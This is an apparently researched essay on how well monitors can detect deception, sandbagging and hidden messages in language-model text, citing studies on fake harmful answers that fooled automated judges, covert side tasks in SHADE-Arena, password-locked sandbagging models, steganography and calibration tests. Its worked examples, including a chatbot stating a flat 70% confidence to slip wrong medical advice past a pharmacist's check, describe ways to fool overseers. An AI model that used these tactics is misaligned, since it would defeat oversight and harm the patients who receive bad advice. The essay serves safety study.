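This may be a habit from training rather than deception. Such a habit probably matters more to a text-based confidence monitor in everyday use than a cover-up that happens once in a million transcripts, because it makes wording a less reliable sign of accuracy across many answers.

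AISI compared recent Claude models in a test where the model takes over a task whose earlier steps have already compromised safety research. Anthropic reprints the results, in which the model's reasoning and output disagreed at a rate of 5.0% for Mythos Preview, 15.6% for the later Mythos 5 and 1.6% for Opus 5. Newer models are therefore not consistently better or worse. Because the test begins after misconduct has already occurred, these rates don't measure how often reasoning and output disagree in ordinary use.

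### Wrong answers that sound expert

Many models will write answers that sound competent but contain deliberate errors, if given the option. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026) studied how models respond to harmful requests, such as for help with a chemical weapon. Besides refusing or complying, a model can pretend to comply by writing something that looks dangerous but doesn't work, which the researchers call strategic dishonesty.

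A model that gives a malicious user a fake recipe knowingly presents a wrong answer as a good one, like the chatbot that knows ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin and writes "Yes, ibuprofen is fine". The motive for the fake recipe is much better, since it protects everyone else, but it also misleads an overseer who reads it.

To find out which models prefer this strategy, the researchers gave more than 80 models a set of harmful requests. According to a Paper Notes summary of the study, they told each model in the prompt that it had to sacrifice honesty, helpfulness or harmlessness, and gave an example of each option. The model reasoned about the choice, picked an option and wrote its answer.

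Many leading models chose to sacrifice honesty, but it was hard to predict which ones would, even among models from the same developer. Grok-3 almost never did, whereas Grok-3-mini and Grok-4 often did. Panfilov and colleagues tested whether the type of training, the use of reasoning or a general tendency to lie explained the differences, and none clearly did. More capable models were not significantly more likely to choose dishonesty (the correlation was 0.21 across 41 models).

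This is evidence that models are inclined to deceive, but only when the prompt presents deception as one of three acceptable options. A model that would normally refuse might fake an answer once the prompt suggests it. The preference also concerns harmful requests, where a model can see lying as the responsible choice, so it may not extend to medical advice or reports about the model's own work.

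### Eight judges that couldn't tell

A separate experiment tested how convincing the fakes were. This time, the researchers explicitly told models not to refuse, and to write an answer that looked harmful but was safe and intentionally flawed. They removed any refusals and gave the remaining answers to eight automated judges, which assess whether an answer provides real help with something harmful. The fakes fooled every output-based monitor the researchers tested.

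More capable models wrote more convincing fake answers. According to the Paper Notes summary, the judges' scores for successful harmful help rose with a model's general ability, even though all the answers were supposed to be useless. StrongReject and HarmScore are meant to assess an answer's usefulness separately from the model's willingness to give it, but they were fooled too. LlamaGuard seemed to do best, but only because it often failed to recognise harmful answers in general.

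The basic problem was that the judges lacked the expertise to check the content. The researchers point out that non-experts can't reliably check a chemical formula either. A text-based confidence monitor would have the same difficulty whenever a model knows much more than the monitor does. However, nobody tested such a monitor on these answers.

The fakes could distort a safety test in two ways. If a judge accepts them as real, the model looks more willing to cause harm than it is. If an expert finds the errors but doesn't realise they are deliberate, the model seems to know less than it does. This is the same result as sandbagging, even if the model only meant to protect the public.

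### What the probes detected

Activation probes detected the fakes much better than the judges did. Panfilov and colleagues trained their probes on pairs of examples in which a model received honest or dishonest instructions about the same fact. They tested the probes on three models that anyone can download (QwQ-32B, Qwen3-32B and Nemotron-32B). The probes flagged 99.6% to 100% of the fake answers and 0.5% to 4.8% of answers to ordinary requests.

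Even those false alarm rates would matter if fakes were rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are fake and the probe flags all of them. At a false alarm rate of 0.5%, it would also flag about 50 ordinary answers, so two thirds of its flags would be right. At 4.8%, it would flag about 475, and about one flag in six would be right.

The comparison was also fairly easy, because the fake answers differed from the ordinary ones in topic as well as honesty. A probe that reacted only to dangerous subjects could have done well. The researchers ran a harder test with mathematics problems, which they rewrote to sound harmful or harmless while keeping the same structure. If a model could solve the harmless version but got the harmful one wrong, the error was probably deliberate.

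On these problems, the probes had an average F1 score of only 0.49, scoring above 0.75 on larger models but failing on small ones. The F1 score combines the share of dishonest answers caught with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Two language models that looked for deception in the reasoning traces did about as well, averaging 0.44 and 0.47. They needed only text, but they relied on the monitored models openly stating their intention to deceive, which a more careful model might not do.

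A further experiment suggests that the probes had found something that influences whether a model lies. Without any intervention, about 52% of the answers in one mathematics test were deliberately wrong. This fell to 5% when the researchers pushed the model's activations in the direction that the probe associated with honesty, and rose to 96% when they pushed the other way. The probe also worked on a version of QwQ-32B that the researchers had trained to lie about harmful-sounding problems without being told to, so it wasn't just detecting a request to lie.

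### Keeping a secret on request

Anthropic tested how well Mythos Preview could hide its actions when told to. In SHADE-Arena, a collection of long computer tasks, a model must complete an ordinary job and a harmful side task without a monitor detecting the side task. The monitor was another Claude model that could read the reasoning trace. Mythos Preview completed the side task undetected about 4% to 5% of the time, compared with 0% to 3% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

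That success rate is low, but Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6 by keeping its reasoning on the ordinary job, which matters for any monitor that reads reasoning. With more room to think, Opus 4.6 attempted the side task more often, but it mentioned the task in its reasoning on nearly every attempt, so the monitor caught it. A model can therefore sometimes pursue a goal without writing about it, at least when someone has asked it to be discreet.

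Other tests showed limits to its self-control. Researchers asked Mythos Preview and two earlier models to take a harmless action 1% of the time, without giving them a source of randomness. None took the action in 4,000 attempts. A deceptive model might want to mislead people too rarely for testers to notice, and these models would struggle to do that unaided. In another test, the models had to keep a password secret while an investigator tried to extract it, and none did so reliably over long conversations.

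Anthropic concludes with moderate confidence that Mythos Preview couldn't have hidden a consistent harmful goal from its assessment. The main gap in this argument is that a model could deliberately underperform on tests of its ability to hide things. The company hadn't trained the model specifically to do its best on these tests, and such training might have revealed more ability.

### Hidden abilities and a team of auditors

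Skilled auditors can fail to recognise a model that hides its abilities, even with weeks of work. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic ran a contest between two teams. One team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them underperformed on at least one test, and three were harmless. The other team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

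The sandbagging models were model organisms, meaning researchers had trained them to show the unwanted behaviour. Each one did badly on certain tests unless its prompt contained a password. The password gave no help with the questions, but it had to raise the model's score by at least 10 percentage points on at least one test. This showed that the model had the ability but did not use it without the password.

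In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They could read the models' outputs, try different prompts and use activation probes, but they couldn't train the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. If they had called every model harmless, they would have been right about three of the five.

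They then had another 80 person-hours with the same models, without learning how well they had done the first time. This time they could train the models on up to 16 worked examples of test questions. They identified a sandbagging model they had missed before, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

Much of the auditors' trouble came from relying on what the models wrote. The harmless models had quirks that looked suspicious, while the sandbagging models' failures could pass for ordinary lack of ability. Using the probes worked better than reading the text, and they correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model on many tests. But they also reacted to some of the harmless quirks, and the auditors found it hard to know how far to trust the probes.

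The results depended partly on how hard the first team tried to fool the auditors. In an earlier trial with simpler models, the auditors had only 40 person-hours and could use only outputs and prompts. Those methods mostly worked, although the auditors missed one sandbagging model. The later failure shows that auditors can't treat a lack of suspicious text as proof that a model has shown its full ability, though they might still catch a clumsy attempt at sandbagging.

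### One correct example

Training the models recovered hidden abilities better than it detected sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues found that after training on a single correct answer to a test question, the sandbagging models performed at their full level on that test. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a higher score after training didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

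A developer who mainly wants to know how dangerous a model could be may only need to train every model on a few correct examples before measuring its abilities, without first working out which models are sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this as a short-term measure. The examples need to come from the test being used, because training on other tests didn't reliably restore performance. Training the models not to refuse didn't reliably restore it either.

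This result calls for caution for two reasons. A model that underperforms because it lacks a password may be easier to restore than one pursuing its own goal, because the second might resist the training. The tests also had clear right answers, and correct examples may be much harder to write for open-ended tasks. Customers and outside auditors who can see only text usually can't train the model.

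The contest is strong evidence that a model can underperform without being detected, but it is no evidence that models would do so on their own, because the researchers trained these models to do it. It may also have been harder for the auditors than a natural case, because the training let the models underperform without first reasoning about it, which left no written plan for the auditors to find. A model that sandbags on its own might have to reason about it in writing first, as Mythos Preview did when it chose its interval. The researchers couldn't estimate how often auditors would succeed in general, because they had only one team of auditors and ten models across the trial and the main contest.

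A confidence monitor could work perfectly and still not help with sandbagging. If a model deliberately gives wrong answers to a test of dangerous skills, a good monitor will correctly score those answers as probably wrong. An overseer would be mistaken to conclude from those scores that the model couldn't have given the right answers.

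## How much can any monitor learn from text alone?

A monitor that reads only text is limited by how much a model's misleading answers differ from its honest ones. If there is no difference, even the best possible monitor can only guess. If there is a small difference, the monitor can do slightly better than guessing on a single answer and much better across hundreds of answers. The size of the difference is unknown for a model that is trying to hide its deception, so an overseer can't tell from the mathematical limits how close a real monitor is to them.

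### A limit on every detector

Suppose 30% of a model's honest answers contain a hedge, compared with 10% of its misleading ones, a difference of 0.2. Total variation distance (TV) is the largest such difference for any feature a text could have, including combinations of features too complicated for a person to describe. TV is 0 if every text is equally common among honest and misleading answers, and 1 if no text can occur in both groups.

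Whether a particular monitor flags a text is also a feature of that text, so the share of misleading answers it flags can exceed the share of honest answers it flags by at most TV. If TV is 0.2 and the monitor flags 5% of honest answers, it can catch at most 25% of misleading ones.

Averaging this limit over all false alarm rates gives a limit on AUROC, which Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, state as:

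AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most misleading answers a monitor can catch at a 5% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 15% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 55% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 95% |

Sadasivan and colleagues applied the formula to AI and human text, but it holds for any two sources of text. They expect detection to get harder as models get better at imitating people. Their evidence is limited because nobody can calculate the true total variation distance between two sources of ordinary language. They estimated it for GPT-2 models by sorting all tokens into five groups and comparing the sequences of groups. By this estimate, larger models were closer to human text. A deceptive model probably has an easier task, because it has to imitate its own style rather than people's.

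### Knowing the subject

A real monitor can fall far short of this limit. The best possible detector compares how likely an honest model would be to produce a text with how likely a misleading one would be. This requires information about how each of them writes.

On the ibuprofen question, an honest model always advises against the drug and a misleading one always recommends it, so TV is 1 and perfect detection is possible in principle. But a monitor with no medical knowledge can't tell which reply is honest. If it rates "yes" and "no" as equally likely to be true, it can judge only by the wording. When a model uses the same wording for both replies, this monitor can do no better than chance, though a pharmacist would spot the bad advice.

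### Many answers instead of one

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accept the formula but argue that it is too pessimistic when a detector can read many texts from the same source, because small differences add up. They calculate that the number of independent texts needed is proportional to 1/TV², so halving TV quadruples the number.

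Suppose a chatbot hedges in 30% of its answers when it is honest and in 20% when it is misleading. An overseer can learn very little from one answer. Over 400 answers, the honest chatbot should hedge about 120 times and the misleading one about 80 times, and the actual counts will usually be within 20 of these numbers. An overseer who used a cut-off of 100 would misjudge either chatbot less than 2% of the time.

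Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on text from GPT-2. Giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. In another test, paraphrasing reduced detection by about 15%, but the detector still did better on longer passages. GPT-2 is old, so we can infer little about current models from these numbers, but the principle doesn't depend on the model. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) agrees that the original limit looks too pessimistic because it ignores how many texts a detector can collect.

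More answers don't help if TV is 0. For example, if a chatbot writes "about 80% sure" under every answer, an overseer can't use stated confidence to tell the answers apart, however many it reads. The calculation also assumes that the texts are independent. Chakraborty and colleagues show that a detector needs more texts when they are related. In the extreme case, 400 answers that copy one template give an overseer no more information than one answer.

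A bigger problem for a clinic is the assumption that a source is either always honest or always misleading. Suppose a model misleads in one answer out of 1,000. The TV between its output and an honest model's is a thousandth of what it would be if every answer were misleading, so by the same formula, an overseer would need about a million times as many answers to notice. Even then, the overseer would learn that the model sometimes misleads people, but not which patients got bad advice.

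An overseer could instead collect many samples of the model's answer to one important question by asking it hundreds of times. But the overseer would also need examples of how the model words honest and misleading answers to that question. Researchers can train model organisms to produce such examples, though a model with its own reasons to deceive might word its deception differently.

### Dr. Yamamoto's study

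In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) argue that a supervisor who sees only text can't verify whether a model is honest. They focus mainly on models that make things up, not ones that deceive to further a goal. In their example, a user asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. An honest model reports the conclusion if the study exists and declines to answer if it doesn't.

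They prove two theorems about this situation. One concerns a model that sees only the question, so it must respond the same way whether or not the study exists. If honesty means doing the right thing at least 90% of the time in both cases, the model would have to report the conclusion 90% of the time and decline 90% of the time. That adds up to 180%, which is impossible. The same contradiction arises for any standard above 50%.

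The proof is correct, but it is about what a model can know and doesn't include a monitor. It also assumes the same model in two different worlds. Real models learn from text about the world, so if Yamamoto's study were famous, the training data would probably have included it and the model would respond differently. The theorem applies to obscure or very recent facts, where the training data might be the same either way, and only if the model can't look anything up.

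The other theorem is about whether training could teach a model to be honest when it can search for documents. A supervisor rewards the model's answers but can put only limited effort into checking each one. If the claim about Yamamoto takes more effort than that to check, the supervisor sees the same question and the same answer whether or not the study exists. The reward is therefore the same in both cases, so training changes the model in the same way. Mason and Anand conclude that the model can't learn to answer when the study exists and decline when it doesn't.

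They checked part of this argument with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, and confirmed that identical observations lead to identical changes. The step from there to "can't learn" is the weaker part, and they acknowledge that it is informal. A model also learns from questions that its supervisor can check. If it learns from those to decline whenever a search finds nothing, it might decline the Yamamoto question too, even though nobody rewarded it for declining that one. Researchers have to test whether a habit like that carries over.

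Mason and Anand also show that adding more monitors doesn't help if each one sees only the previous one's verdict, because no new information enters the chain. They exempt a second monitor that rereads the original answer, because it might have more knowledge of the subject or more time to check.

Neither theorem shows that monitors fail on claims they can check. The interaction between ibuprofen and warfarin is well documented, so a monitor that can consult a drug reference could easily catch the chatbot's bad advice. The theorem about training assumes that checking takes too much effort. That will often be true in practice, and a deceptive model could mislead people mainly on claims that take a lot of effort to check.

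### Measurements on small models

Mason and Anand also asked models from four families how confident they were in their answers. Stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.28 to 0.36, which is worse than guessing, because the models stated the most confidence in plausible made-up answers.

An AUROC consistently below 0.5 still contains information. Reversing the scores would turn AUROCs of 0.28–0.36 into 0.64–0.72, so these models' text did help to distinguish facts from inventions, but in the opposite direction from what a user would expect. A monitor can't safely reverse scores in general, because the direction seems to depend on the models and the questions. In the tests of SELFDOUBT, stated confidence worked in the expected direction, with an average AUROC of 0.75.

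In the main experiment, four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters each answered 200 questions. Half had known answers, and the other half invited made-up answers, for example by asking about fictional people or future events. Answer length had an AUROC of 0.63, and no combination of text features exceeded 0.70. Token entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probabilities more evenly over the possible next tokens, reached 0.757.

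These AUROCs measure how well each signal separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones, not right answers from wrong ones, so they are not comparable with SELFDOUBT's 0.79. Someone who read only the questions could often tell which were answerable, since a question about next Thursday's rain is obviously not.

In a more practical comparison, Mason and Anand used different signals to choose which responses to check, and replaced any inventions they found with a refusal. Without any checking, the models' responses were acceptable 75.8% of the time. The row for random checking is a calculation that assumes every check finds and fixes any error.

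| How they chose responses to check | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random (calculated) | 78.2% | 80.6% | 83.1% |
| By length | 79.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| By token entropy | 81.7% | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| By entropy, with a lookup for citations | 81.1% | 87.7% | 91.8% |

Entropy was better than length at every level, but only by 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points. Length also beat random checking, so text alone helped somewhat in finding inventions, even though the theorems might suggest it is useless. But none of these models had a reason to disguise its inventions, and a deceptive model could easily write shorter ones.

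Entropy misled the monitor on citations because a model can produce a plausible but non-existent reference fluently, with low entropy, whereas the details of a real one tend to make it less certain. A monitor that treats high entropy as a warning would therefore flag real references more often than invented ones. Mason and Anand fixed this by checking whether the cited source exists. Their explanation of the signal is not entirely consistent, since they sometimes say that inventions in general have lower entropy and sometimes that they have higher entropy.

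### Hidden messages

Steganography, the practice of hiding a message in text so that an observer doesn't notice there is one, raises a similar problem. The standard example has two prisoners who plan an escape by letter while a warden reads everything they send. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as deciding whether a letter is innocent or contains a hidden message. He measures the prisoners' security by how close the two kinds of letter are, using a quantity called relative entropy:

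D = Σ P(x) × log₂(P(x) / Q(x))

Here P(x) is the probability of letter x when the prisoners are innocent, Q(x) is its probability when they are hiding something, and the sum covers every possible letter. Suppose there are only two possible letters, one that mentions the weather and one that doesn't. Innocent prisoners send each half the time, while prisoners who are hiding something mention the weather a quarter of the time. Then D is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.75), or about 0.21.

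If D is 0, the two kinds of letter have the same distribution, so TV is 0 too. Cachin calls such a system perfectly secure, because the warden can only guess. If D is above 0, the warden may be able to do better than guessing. But a warden who never accuses innocent prisoners will miss at least 2^−D of the hidden messages, which is 93% when D is 0.1.

The definition depends on knowing what innocent text looks like. Cachin points out that a message encrypted to look like random characters would be perfectly secure if innocent prisoners also sent random characters, but no warden would allow that. He also counts a message as steganography only if the receiver learns something from it.

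*A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 148 methods for hiding messages in text and 60 countermeasures, and describes a shift from rules of thumb to methods with provable security. This shows that people can design systems that hide messages very well, but not that a language model can do the same by itself while answering a question.

### The steganographic gap

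*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) argues that definitions of steganography like Cachin's don't suit a model's reasoning, because nobody has a collection of reasoning traces known to be free of hidden messages, and normal reasoning varies a lot between models. It proposes testing whether a text helps one reader more than another instead.

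They compare a Receiver, which may know how to decode the text, with a Sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Each attempts a task with and without the text. The benefit to each reader is its score with the text minus its score without it, and:

steganographic gap = Receiver's benefit − Sentinel's benefit

Suppose a reasoning trace raises the Receiver's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the Sentinel's from 50% to 60%. The benefits are 40 and 10 percentage points, so the gap is 30 points. Dividing this by the Receiver's benefit gives a normalised gap of 0.75, so three quarters of the trace's usefulness was available only to the Receiver.

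Anwar and colleagues tested this on models they had trained to use private code words when tracking a series of coin flips. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the Sentinel had learned none of the code words, and close to zero when the Receiver and Sentinel were the same model. With a simpler code, letting the Sentinel reason for longer reduced the gap. Another model, trained to rewrite the traces so that the Sentinel could use them, almost eliminated the gap.

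The gap was not positive when the signal was in the tone. The researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide on each loan from its own summary. In the training data, English applicants were always rejected and Welsh applicants always accepted. The model learned to describe English applicants negatively and Welsh ones positively without mentioning nationality. But the Sentinel and the Receiver could both predict the decisions from the summaries with about 88% accuracy. The summaries were biased but not steganographic, because any capable reader could pick up the tone.

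The measure also depends on the task the auditor chooses. In one test, the researchers put the words of some mathematical reasoning into a cipher but left the numbers readable. The gap was near zero when the task was to solve the problem, because the numbers were enough, but large when the task was to spot remarks showing that the model knew it was being tested. An auditor who chose only the first task would have missed the hidden remarks. A deceptive Receiver could also do badly on purpose to shrink the gap, or act on a hidden message only after the test.

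### What current models can hide

Some models can hide a short message when told how. In *NEST*, Karpov (2026) asked 34 models to answer an ordinary question while hiding a sequence of numbers in the reply. When the sequence had four digits in total, Claude Opus 4.5 hid 92% of the individual numbers correctly and got the whole sequence right 54% of the time. With 50 digits, its accuracy on individual numbers fell to 12%.

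The monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the question and the reply without knowing the encoding method. In the results Karpov examined for three leading models, the monitor missed at least 88% of the hidden sequences, and about 99% of Opus 4.5's when each number was a single digit. So for short messages, encoding the message correctly was harder than making the reply look normal.

Hiding reasoning was much harder. Karpov chose problems that each of five models could usually solve by reasoning openly but not by answering immediately. The models then had to work out the answer secretly while replying to an unrelated question. An attempt counted as a success only if the hidden answer was right, the monitor detected nothing, and the model couldn't solve the same problem without hidden reasoning. The success rate was usually zero and never exceeded 11% for any combination of model and problem type.

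Models did better when they wrote 400 full stops before answering, which gives them extra computation but nowhere to write intermediate steps. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems this way that it failed to solve covertly, and none the other way around.

These results are good evidence that the tested models couldn't reason secretly on request, at least with the method they were given. They are weaker evidence about what a model could do after training or with a method of its own. Refusals also lowered some scores, and Claude Opus 4.7 was left out of the reasoning test because it refused the preliminary task. Stronger models have come out since the newest ones tested, and the ability to hide numbers had already improved from one Claude Opus model to the next.

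A hidden message also needs a receiver that can decode it. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) collected 7,200 replies from three models instructed to hide a message. In 168 of those replies, a program could reconstruct the message but the model meant to decode it failed.

The researchers then gave the same 158 texts to all three models. Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one. On a separate set of 72 texts, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 5 messages to 57 when the researchers explained how to extract them. Recovering a message therefore depends heavily on which model reads the text and what it has been told.

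### Hidden doubt needs no receiver

Hiding doubt is easier for a model than hiding a message. A hidden message requires a code that makes the text vary with the secret, and a receiver who can read it. To hide doubt, the model only has to stop its text from varying with how sure it is, and writing every answer in the same ordinary tone would be enough.

The steganographic gap wouldn't detect a chatbot that states its right and wrong answers in exactly the same way. The wording doesn't help any reader tell them apart, so the Receiver's benefit and the Sentinel's are both zero, and so is the gap. A model can keep a level tone without secret reasoning, so it isn't reassuring that current models are bad at such reasoning.

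A model can hide doubt more easily in a short final answer than in a long reasoning trace. If it has to work through a difficult question in writing, it will often reveal the alternatives it considered, as DeepSeek R1 did. A model that already knows the truth may have no doubt to hide in either place.

Hidden messages could matter for a confidence monitor if the monitor is a copy of the model it checks. The model might word a bad answer so that the copy recognises it and lets it through. Gemini's success at decoding the 158 texts fits this concern, since Gemini had written 153 of them, though it may just be better at decoding. Using a different model as the monitor would make such a signal less likely to work, but it wouldn't help against a model that keeps its tone level.

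## Does checking stated confidence against results solve the problem?

Checking stated confidence against results will expose a model that overstates its confidence on average, but a model can pass this check and still hide which of its answers are wrong. The overseer collects many answers, finds out which were right and compares the results with the model's stated confidence. How much this reveals depends on which score the overseer uses, how many answers it checks and what the model stands to gain.

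### Calibrated but uninformative

A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right and writes "80%" under every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is only 0.5. *CALIBER* (2026) reports AUROC alongside calibration for this reason.

Good overall calibration can also hide a group of answers where the model is badly wrong. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions at 80% confidence. It gets all 50 questions about warfarin wrong and 800 of the other 950 right, so it is right 80% of the time overall. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) found a gap of this kind in a multilingual model tested in Portuguese. The model's calibration error was 0.045 overall but 0.312 in one category, "datetime", though this measure tends to overstate the error in small groups.

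A good AUROC is not conclusive either. In a simulation in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), a program that based its confidence only on how hard each question was, not on the answers, had perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.83. A deceptive model could get similar scores by basing its stated confidence on difficulty, without revealing which answers it had deliberately got wrong.

### Passing a test without any knowledge

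Economists and statisticians have studied a more extreme version of this problem, in which a weather forecaster knows nothing about the weather but wants to look like an expert. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who can make random choices can end up calibrated whatever the weather does.

*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a simple example with a weaker test, which only compares the average forecast with the fraction of rainy days. The forecaster keeps a running total of forecasts minus outcomes, counting rain as 1 and a dry day as 0. It forecasts 0.5 when the total is zero, 1 when it is negative and 0 when it is positive. After every day, the total is either +0.5 or −0.5, so after 100 days the two differ by only 0.005.

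The full calibration test is harder to beat because it compares forecasts with outcomes separately at each stated probability. Foster and Vohra (2011) prove in *Calibration* that it can still be beaten. Their proof treats forecasting as a game against nature. A forecaster who knew nature's odds in advance could repeat them, with some rounding, and be calibrated. A standard theorem about two-player games then implies that a single randomised strategy lets the forecaster do almost as well without knowing the odds.

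A more sophisticated test doesn't necessarily help. *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) uses a similar argument to show that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that ends in finite time and rarely rejects correct forecasts. Olszewski and Sandroni extended this result to tests that can run forever, provided they use only the outcomes and forecasts so far.

Pomatto (2021), in *Testable forecasts*, describes a simple trick. Suppose a forecaster predicts whether each of the next ten days will be wet or dry, and passes if it gave the sequence that occurred a higher probability than a benchmark did. There are 1,024 possible sequences. The forecaster copies the benchmark's probabilities, then picks one sequence at random, lowers its probability to zero and slightly raises the probability of every other sequence. It fails only if the sequence it ruled out occurs,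 which has a 1 in 1,024 chance.

### Which assumptions hold for a language model

We can apply these theorems to a language model by replacing "it rains" with "the answer is right", but some of their assumptions then hold better than others.

| Assumption | Does it hold for a language model? |
|---|---|
| The forecaster knows the test | Often, since calibration is easy to guess |
| The forecaster can make random choices | Partly, since models usually sample their text |
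| The forecaster learns each result before the next forecast | Rarely in separate chats, sometimes for an agent with a memory |
| The tester can't rule out any pattern of results | Usually not, since the tester can choose and shuffle the questions |
| The tester sees only the forecasts made along the way | Not if the tester can run the model on other questions |
| The tester judges one forecaster alone | Not if other models estimate the same answers |
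| Computing power is unlimited | No |

The assumption about patterns matters most in practice. If an overseer draws questions at random from a large pool, the results shouldn't follow an arbitrary pattern over time. Pomatto shows that a tester who can rule out enough possibilities can design a test that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing.

*Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction* (Dekel and Feinberg, 2005) describes a test that works without such restrictions, but the forecaster must commit in advance to a probability for every possible future. An overseer with a fixed copy of a model could get some of these probabilities by asking the model how confident it would be after various imaginary results. However, the test can fail a forecaster in finite time but never pass one, so it has little practical use.

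Comparing forecasters is more promising. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) prove in *Comparative Testing of Experts* that if one of two experts knows the true odds, a simple test can identify which one in a fixed time. A natural way to compare two forecasters is by the probability each gave to what happened. Suppose eight of ten answers are right. A model that gave every answer an 80% chance of being right gave those results a probability of about 0.007. A model that gave 95% to the eight right answers and 30% to the two wrong ones gave the results a probability of about 0.33, nearly 50 times as much.

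Comparing the model with a second one could expose it if it is vaguer than it needs to be, but only if the second model is well informed and honest. Two copies of a deceptive model could be equally vague. Foster and Vohra also mention in their survey a result that two forecasters can both pass a comparative test even if neither knows the truth.

The remaining option is a test that runs quickly but that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by solving very hard computational problems. Fortnow and Vohra (2009) designed such a test in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*. In their simplest version, the outcomes spell out a large number and then its prime factors, so a forecaster that always passes must be able to find the factors. Beating every possible test can therefore be impractical, but a model can still pass an ordinary calibration check by giving its average accuracy as its confidence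 in every answer.

### A forecaster that knows more than it says

Unlike the ignorant forecaster, a deceptive model usually knows more than it wants to reveal. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) studies an expert who knows the true odds, gains from influencing a decision-maker and must stay calibrated to be believed.

In an example from Jain and Perchet, the weather stays the same from one day to the next 80% of the time. An honest expert forecasts an 80% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. Over ten sample days, these forecasts pass the calibration test. Vaguer forecasts of 60% and 40%, each used after a mix of wet and dry days, also pass, but forecasts of 100% and 0% fail. Jain and Perchet prove that, in general, an expert who stays calibrated in the long run can be vaguer than her knowledge allows by merging cases, but can't exaggerate what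 she knows.

A chatbot can blur its confidence to get bad advice past the clinic's pharmacist, who checks every reply that scores below 0.7. Suppose it has 70 replies it knows are right and 30 it knows are wrong, and it writes "70% sure" under all of them. It is perfectly calibrated, because 70% of the replies are right. But if the monitor takes stated confidence at face value, every reply scores 0.7 and the pharmacist checks none of them. An honest model would have stated very low confidence in the 30 wrong replies, so the pharmacist would have checked them.

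Calibration still limits the damage, though it is a weak guarantee for medical advice. If the chatbot stays calibrated, at least 70% of the replies it marks "70% sure" must be right, so it needs at least seven right answers to hide every three wrong ones.

### Scoring rules that reward honesty

A proper scoring rule makes vagueness costly as well as overconfidence. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, define it as a penalty that is lowest, on average, when the forecaster reports the true probability. The standard example is the Brier score, the squared difference between stated confidence and result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) that Damani and colleagues used as a penalty in training. Suppose a model correctly believes it has a 60% chance of being right. The average penalties are:

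- if it states 0.6: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24
- if it states 0.95: 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95² = 0.3625

The difference, 0.1225, is the square of the exaggeration (0.35²). Understating confidence by the same amount would cost just as much.

The Brier score is the sum of calibration error and refinement, which is lower when stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The model that writes "80%" under all 100 answers has no calibration error, so its Brier score of 0.16 is all refinement. Suppose another model also gets 80 right, but writes "95%" under 80 of its answers and "20%" under the other 20. If 76 of the first group and four of the second are right, it is equally well calibrated, but its Brier score is only 0.07.

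An overseer who sees a score of 0.16 still can't tell whether the model was hiding something or couldn't do better. Foster and Vohra's survey makes the general point that proper scoring rules are good for comparing forecasters, but that judging one forecaster alone would require knowing the best achievable score.

A rare lie also barely affects the average penalty. A chatbot that deliberately gives wrong advice about ibuprofen and claims to be 95% sure gets a penalty of about 0.9 on that reply. Over 1,000 replies, this raises its average penalty by only about 0.0009.

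### When misreporting pays

Scoring rules encourage honesty only if the forecaster has nothing more important to gain by misreporting. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) points out that an expert with a stake in the decision will usually have a reason to misreport under ordinary scoring rules. He works out payments that correct for this, but the exact solution requires knowing what each decision is worth to the expert, and nobody can specify a deceptive model's goals that precisely.

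The chance of an audit matters too. Suppose the clinic checks a random 10% of replies and, for each reply checked, deducts 100 times the Brier score from the chatbot's reward. Overstating 60% as 95% then lowers the reward by about 1.2 points per reply on average. If getting a reply past the threshold adds 2 points, the chatbot still gains by lying. The clinic would have to check more than 16% of replies to make honesty the better choice.

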